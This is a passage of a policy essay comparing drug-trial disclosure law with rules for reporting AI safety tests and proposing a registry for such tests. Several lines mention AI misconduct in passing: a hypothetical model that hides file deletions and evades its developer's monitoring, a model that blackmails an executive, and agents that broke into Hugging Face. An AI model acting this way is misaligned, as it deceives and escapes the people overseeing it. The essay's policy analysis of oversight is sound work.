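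A better test would compare company trials whose investigators were free to publish with similar trials whose investigators were not, using the FDA's verdict to identify unfavourable results. Researchers would need the contracts as well as the protocols, and nobody appears to have made this comparison. For now, the evidence from drug trials supports banning sponsors' vetoes but suggests that a ban would release only some of the missing results. Lawmakers have since required companies to register many trials and report the results, regardless of their contracts.

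Journals and drug trial sponsors usually want the same results, because a drug that works makes a better paper. In AI safety, authors and editors may prefer results that hurt the company, since a model that blackmails an executive is more interesting to write about than one that behaves well. Independent researchers may therefore publish too many alarming results, while companies hold back too many of their own.

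## Mandatory disclosure of drug trials and how far it fits AI testing

Banning sponsors from vetoing publication doesn't stop them from hiding a trial by never writing it up. So from the mid-2000s, medical journals and lawmakers began requiring sponsors to disclose trials. Sponsors must now announce most trials that test whether a drug works, post the results by a deadline and, in Europe, let the public read much of what they sent the regulator. Many miss the deadlines, but outsiders can identify the overdue trials, which nobody can do for AI safety tests.

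### From registration to the full report

A registry entry is a public record that a sponsor files before anyone knows how the trial will turn out. *Clinical Trial Registration*, a 2004 statement by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, requires the entry to give the hypothesis, the main outcome, the target number of patients, the funder and the key dates. If a company runs three trials of a painkiller and publishes only the one that succeeded, a reader can find the other two in the registry. A reader can also compare the entry with the paper to see whether the company swapped the main outcome for another, a change that made some failed antidepressant trials look successful.

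Registration was largely voluntary until the committee's 11 member journals, including The Lancet and JAMA, made it a condition of publication. They would consider a trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 only if the sponsor had registered it by the time the first patient joined. Scandals had built support for the requirement. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that in 2004 GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit that accused it of suppressing evidence that its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children.

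The condition gives sponsors a reason to register trials that will fail, because they can't tell at the start which trials will succeed and must register them all to keep the chance of publishing a success in a leading journal. However, a journal can't make a sponsor submit a failed trial for publication. The editors expected sponsors to object that competitors would learn their research plans, and replied that greater public confidence would make up for this disadvantage.

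The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to post results on the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the "primary completion date", when researchers take the last measurement of the main outcome. Sponsors post the results as tables, so they don't need a willing author or an interested editor. A publication clause can't excuse them, because the duty to post is their own. The law was so unclear about which trials it covered that the government had to clarify this with a further rule, in force since 2017. Sponsors must also register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026). That deadline is slightly laxer than the journals' condition.

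The law deliberately exempts phase 1 trials, the small early studies that mainly test safety and dosage. It also allows a company with a certificate of delay to postpone reporting results while it seeks approval for a new drug or a new use.

Because tables can still be selective, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. It began doing this in 2016 but largely paused from 2018 to 2023. A clinical report can run to thousands of pages and describes the methods and results in much more detail than a journal article, so other researchers can redo the analysis instead of trusting the company's summary.

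### How many sponsors comply

Results from the first trials under the 2017 rule were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked all 4,209 trials that they could identify as having results due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 trials (41%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523.

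The FDA's latest figure, announced in April 2026, is that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no reported results (FDA, 2026), compared with 36% in the earlier study. The two analyses selected trials differently, so the improvement may not be real. The agency had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results and mentioned their share prices. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold replied in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (2026) that, in their experience, the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. The 2020 study mostly supports the lawyers. Trials sponsored by the US government, which has no share price to protect, had the worst record, with 31% reported on time. Companies were much more likely than universities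 to report on time, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported, which is as consistent with deliberate withholding as with bankruptcy.

The maximum fine is $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million a year for one trial, according to *Evaluating the current landscape*, a 2025 survey of academic centres. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion by September 2019, but it appears to have collected nothing. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement lists eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021 and no fines. The agency has told researchers that it prefers voluntary compliance, and it refused a petition for fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters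 to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. The notices may well work when the FDA sends them, since the enforcement page shows a response letter for six of the eight.

Europe has done no better under a law that took effect in 2022. Sponsors have 12 months from the end of a trial to post results, or six if the patients are children, according to a complaint by Health Action International (2026) and other health groups. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Bruckner reports that of the first 234 trials due to post results, 116 had them on time, 20 had them late and 98 had none of substance. His team also found 47 supposed results documents that left out the number of participants, some of the main outcomes or both, and regulators had apparently not opened them. In EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), the regulators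 promised more reminders and a regular count of trials with results, but did not promise fines.

Although a third of sponsors ignore the law, it still has a major advantage over a voluntary system because outsiders can measure noncompliance. DeVito's group runs a public website that names each overdue trial and its sponsor.

### Who decides what is commercially confidential

The EMA removes personal data from the clinical reports it publishes, along with non-public information whose release could damage the company's legitimate economic interests. The company marks and justifies each passage it wants to hide, and the agency decides. The agency reported that in the policy's first year it rejected about three-quarters of the commercial redactions companies proposed, and that only about 0.01% of the 1.3 million pages it published contained commercial redactions.

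Drug companies have argued in court that a clinical report is confidential as a whole, because a competitor could use it as a guide to getting its own drug approved. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in January 2020, in cases that PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health brought after others asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for the companies' reports. A company has to show specifically how releasing a given passage would harm it, and can't just call the passage commercially sensitive.

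Redaction is very different in the European trial registry, where national authorities are supposed to supervise sponsors. Citeline's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* describes documents with entire pages blacked out and complaints that the authorities don't challenge this. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) adds that some sponsors redacted even the trial results. Companies have the same commercial interests in both places, so the difference is probably that someone at the EMA reads each proposed redaction and can reject it.

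Confidentiality also makes the American law harder for outsiders to enforce. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't show whether a trial is part of a new drug application, which sometimes determines whether the law covers the trial. DeVito and colleagues had to leave out the trials whose coverage depended on this information, so their count of violations is probably too low.

### What AI companies must report now

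California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice are the closest equivalents for AI. SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, in which large developers must summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from public records requests.

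Developers may redact what they publish, without an official's prior approval, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Little of this would reveal the hypothetical finding that a model concealed 12 file deletions in 200 tasks. Lost office files fall far short of a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so the developer could leave the result out of its report. The model's trick for evading the company's monitoring comes closer to being covered. SB 53 treats such deception as a critical incident, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even then, the developer would report it to a state office, which from 2027 must publish an annual summary without names.

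The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires more disclosure, but mostly in private. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models before putting it on the market, explaining how they analysed and reduced systemic risks. They have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Loss of control is one of the risks they must assess, so the concealment result would more probably reach EU officials than Californian ones. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

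The code also calls for signatories to include outside evaluators' reports, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. An access agreement signed before the test could therefore keep an evaluator's report from the AI Office. In a drug trial, a contract between sponsor and investigator does not change the sponsor's duty to post results.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires every developer of the most advanced models to test them and report serious incidents. Signing is a convenient way to show compliance with the Act.

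| | Drug trials | SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer reports | Main results of most trials after phase 1 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments; incidents | A report on each advanced model; incidents |
| Who has a list of all tests | The public, through registries | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline | 12 months after the main measurements (US) or the end of the trial (EU) | Release of the model | Before the model goes on the market |
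| Who judges redactions | The EMA, for reports used in approval | The developer, which must explain them | The developer, for the public summary |
| Maximum fine | $14,724 per trial per day in the US; set nationally in the EU | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI rules set stricter deadlines than the medical ones. But neither California nor the EU requires developers to announce a test before running it (second row). This is the important gap, because readers of the final report can't tell which tests are missing.

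### Designing a registry for safety tests

Deciding what counts as a test is harder for AI than for drugs. A drug trial needs patients, an ethics committee and months or years of work, so a sponsor can hardly run one in secret to preview the result. An AI company can rerun a safety test overnight with different prompts. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of looking safe on any one version of a test. If the versions are independent, a company that tries five has an 83% chance of finding at least one that the model passes. It could then register that version and run it again.

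Small choices in testing can change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, found that the scoring method alone could create an apparent effect or reverse it.

A disclosure rule would be more workable if it covered only tests that a company uses to decide on a release or cites in a safety document. Registering every run would create too many entries for readers to follow. Each entry would have to state how many earlier runs addressed the same question, and the company's computers could log those runs automatically. Researchers could still explore freely, but readers would know how many attempts came before a reassuring result.

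Turner's team could check the antidepressant papers against the FDA's files, which exist because a drug needs approval before sale. Most governments don't require approval for AI models, so they have no such files, and a legislator would have to create the list directly. China is a partial exception, since it makes providers of public chatbots file a security assessment before launch. The AI Office is an obvious place to keep the list because it already receives the model reports, and embedded evaluators could check the list against the company's logs.

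A one-year deadline would be nearly useless because models are replaced too quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and three successors by the following February, so at least an outline of the results should be public on the day of release. But a deadline tied only to release would miss models that never go on sale, such as the research model behind most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The American drug law covers trials that a sponsor ends early, and an AI rule could similarly cover unreleased models by making results due on release or 60 days after the test, whichever comes first.

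Publishing a safety test could make it less reliable, because a model may do better once the questions are in its training data. Drug trials don't have this problem, because publishing a trial's protocol doesn't improve a patient's blood pressure. An AI company could partly solve the problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of the question file before the test. The hash is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. An official who later saw the questions could confirm that they were the original ones, and the code would reveal nothing about them to anyone else.

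Some AI test results are also dangerous to publish. Unlike a table of blood pressure readings, a table showing which model gives the best help with a pathogen, and which prompts bring it out, would be useful to people who want to do harm. This is a reason for a cleared official to read the full results and for the public version to leave out methods and perhaps exact scores, but not for the company to decide alone what to cut. The EMA's procedure, in which the developer would justify each passage it wants removed and an official would decide, would suit AI quite well if the official could decide in days.

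The main lesson from the drug laws about sanctions is that fines achieve little if nobody imposes them. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as "large". A daily fine at the FDA's rate would reach that sum in 68 days and keep growing. A modest automatic penalty would probably be more effective than either fine, because no official would have to decide to confront a powerful company. The registry could also automatically publish the name of each overdue test and its developer.

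### Proposals from AI researchers, and some replies

Some AI researchers want to copy the medical journals. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that conferences and journals encourage or require authors to register their plans in advance, or at least ask those who didn't to explain why. It also recommends that reviewers ask how many model and prompt configurations the authors tried. *Reproducibility* (2025) favours a mandate but acknowledges that preregistration can lengthen projects and add to researchers' stress, and that publishers and reviewers would have to agree to it.

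*Safety Under Scaffolding* shows that preregistration is practical in AI safety evaluation, though it describes the practice as "virtually non-existent" in the field. The researchers registered 29 analysis choices in advance, reported where they departed from the plan, and removed traces of the surrounding software before scoring so that the scorer couldn't tell which version had produced an answer.

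AI companies don't need journals to reach their customers. A drug company wants its trial in The Lancet because doctors read it, whereas an AI company publishes a system card on its own website, where customers read it. A conference that required registration could therefore improve academic safety research without affecting the tests that decide a release. Large customers have more of the leverage over AI companies that journals had over drug companies in 2005. If a government buying AI services accepted only results from tests registered in advance, a developer would have to register its tests before it knew which results it would want to show.

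Other proposals concern what companies report or who checks it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what a model report should contain about each chemical or biological test so that readers can judge the result. This would help with the vague write-ups that Bruckner found in Europe, but a company could follow the standard for the tests it reports and leave out others. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that governments keep registries of models. Such a registry would list a model but not the tests it failed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which cites the journals' 2004 statement, proposes outside audits of companies' safety practices. An auditor with access to the logs could find an unreported test.

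One objection is that AI testing is too immature for mandatory disclosure. *AI Model Registries* concedes that current evaluations can't guarantee a model's safety. A registry might discourage teams from replacing weak tests, but that risk is manageable because a team could add a better test at any time, and the entry would carry the later date. The more serious risk is that a registry might make weak tests look official. Europe's regulators accepted dozens of documents without usable results, and an AI agency could likewise count entries without reading them.

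A company might also respond to compulsory publication by testing less. Drug companies can hardly do this, because they can't sell a new drug without trials. An AI developer in California has to follow its own published framework, but it writes the framework, so it could quietly drop a test that kept producing embarrassing results. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already obliges developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, so the EU is better placed to require publication. Elsewhere, a law that made developers publish their results would also need to require a minimum set of tests.
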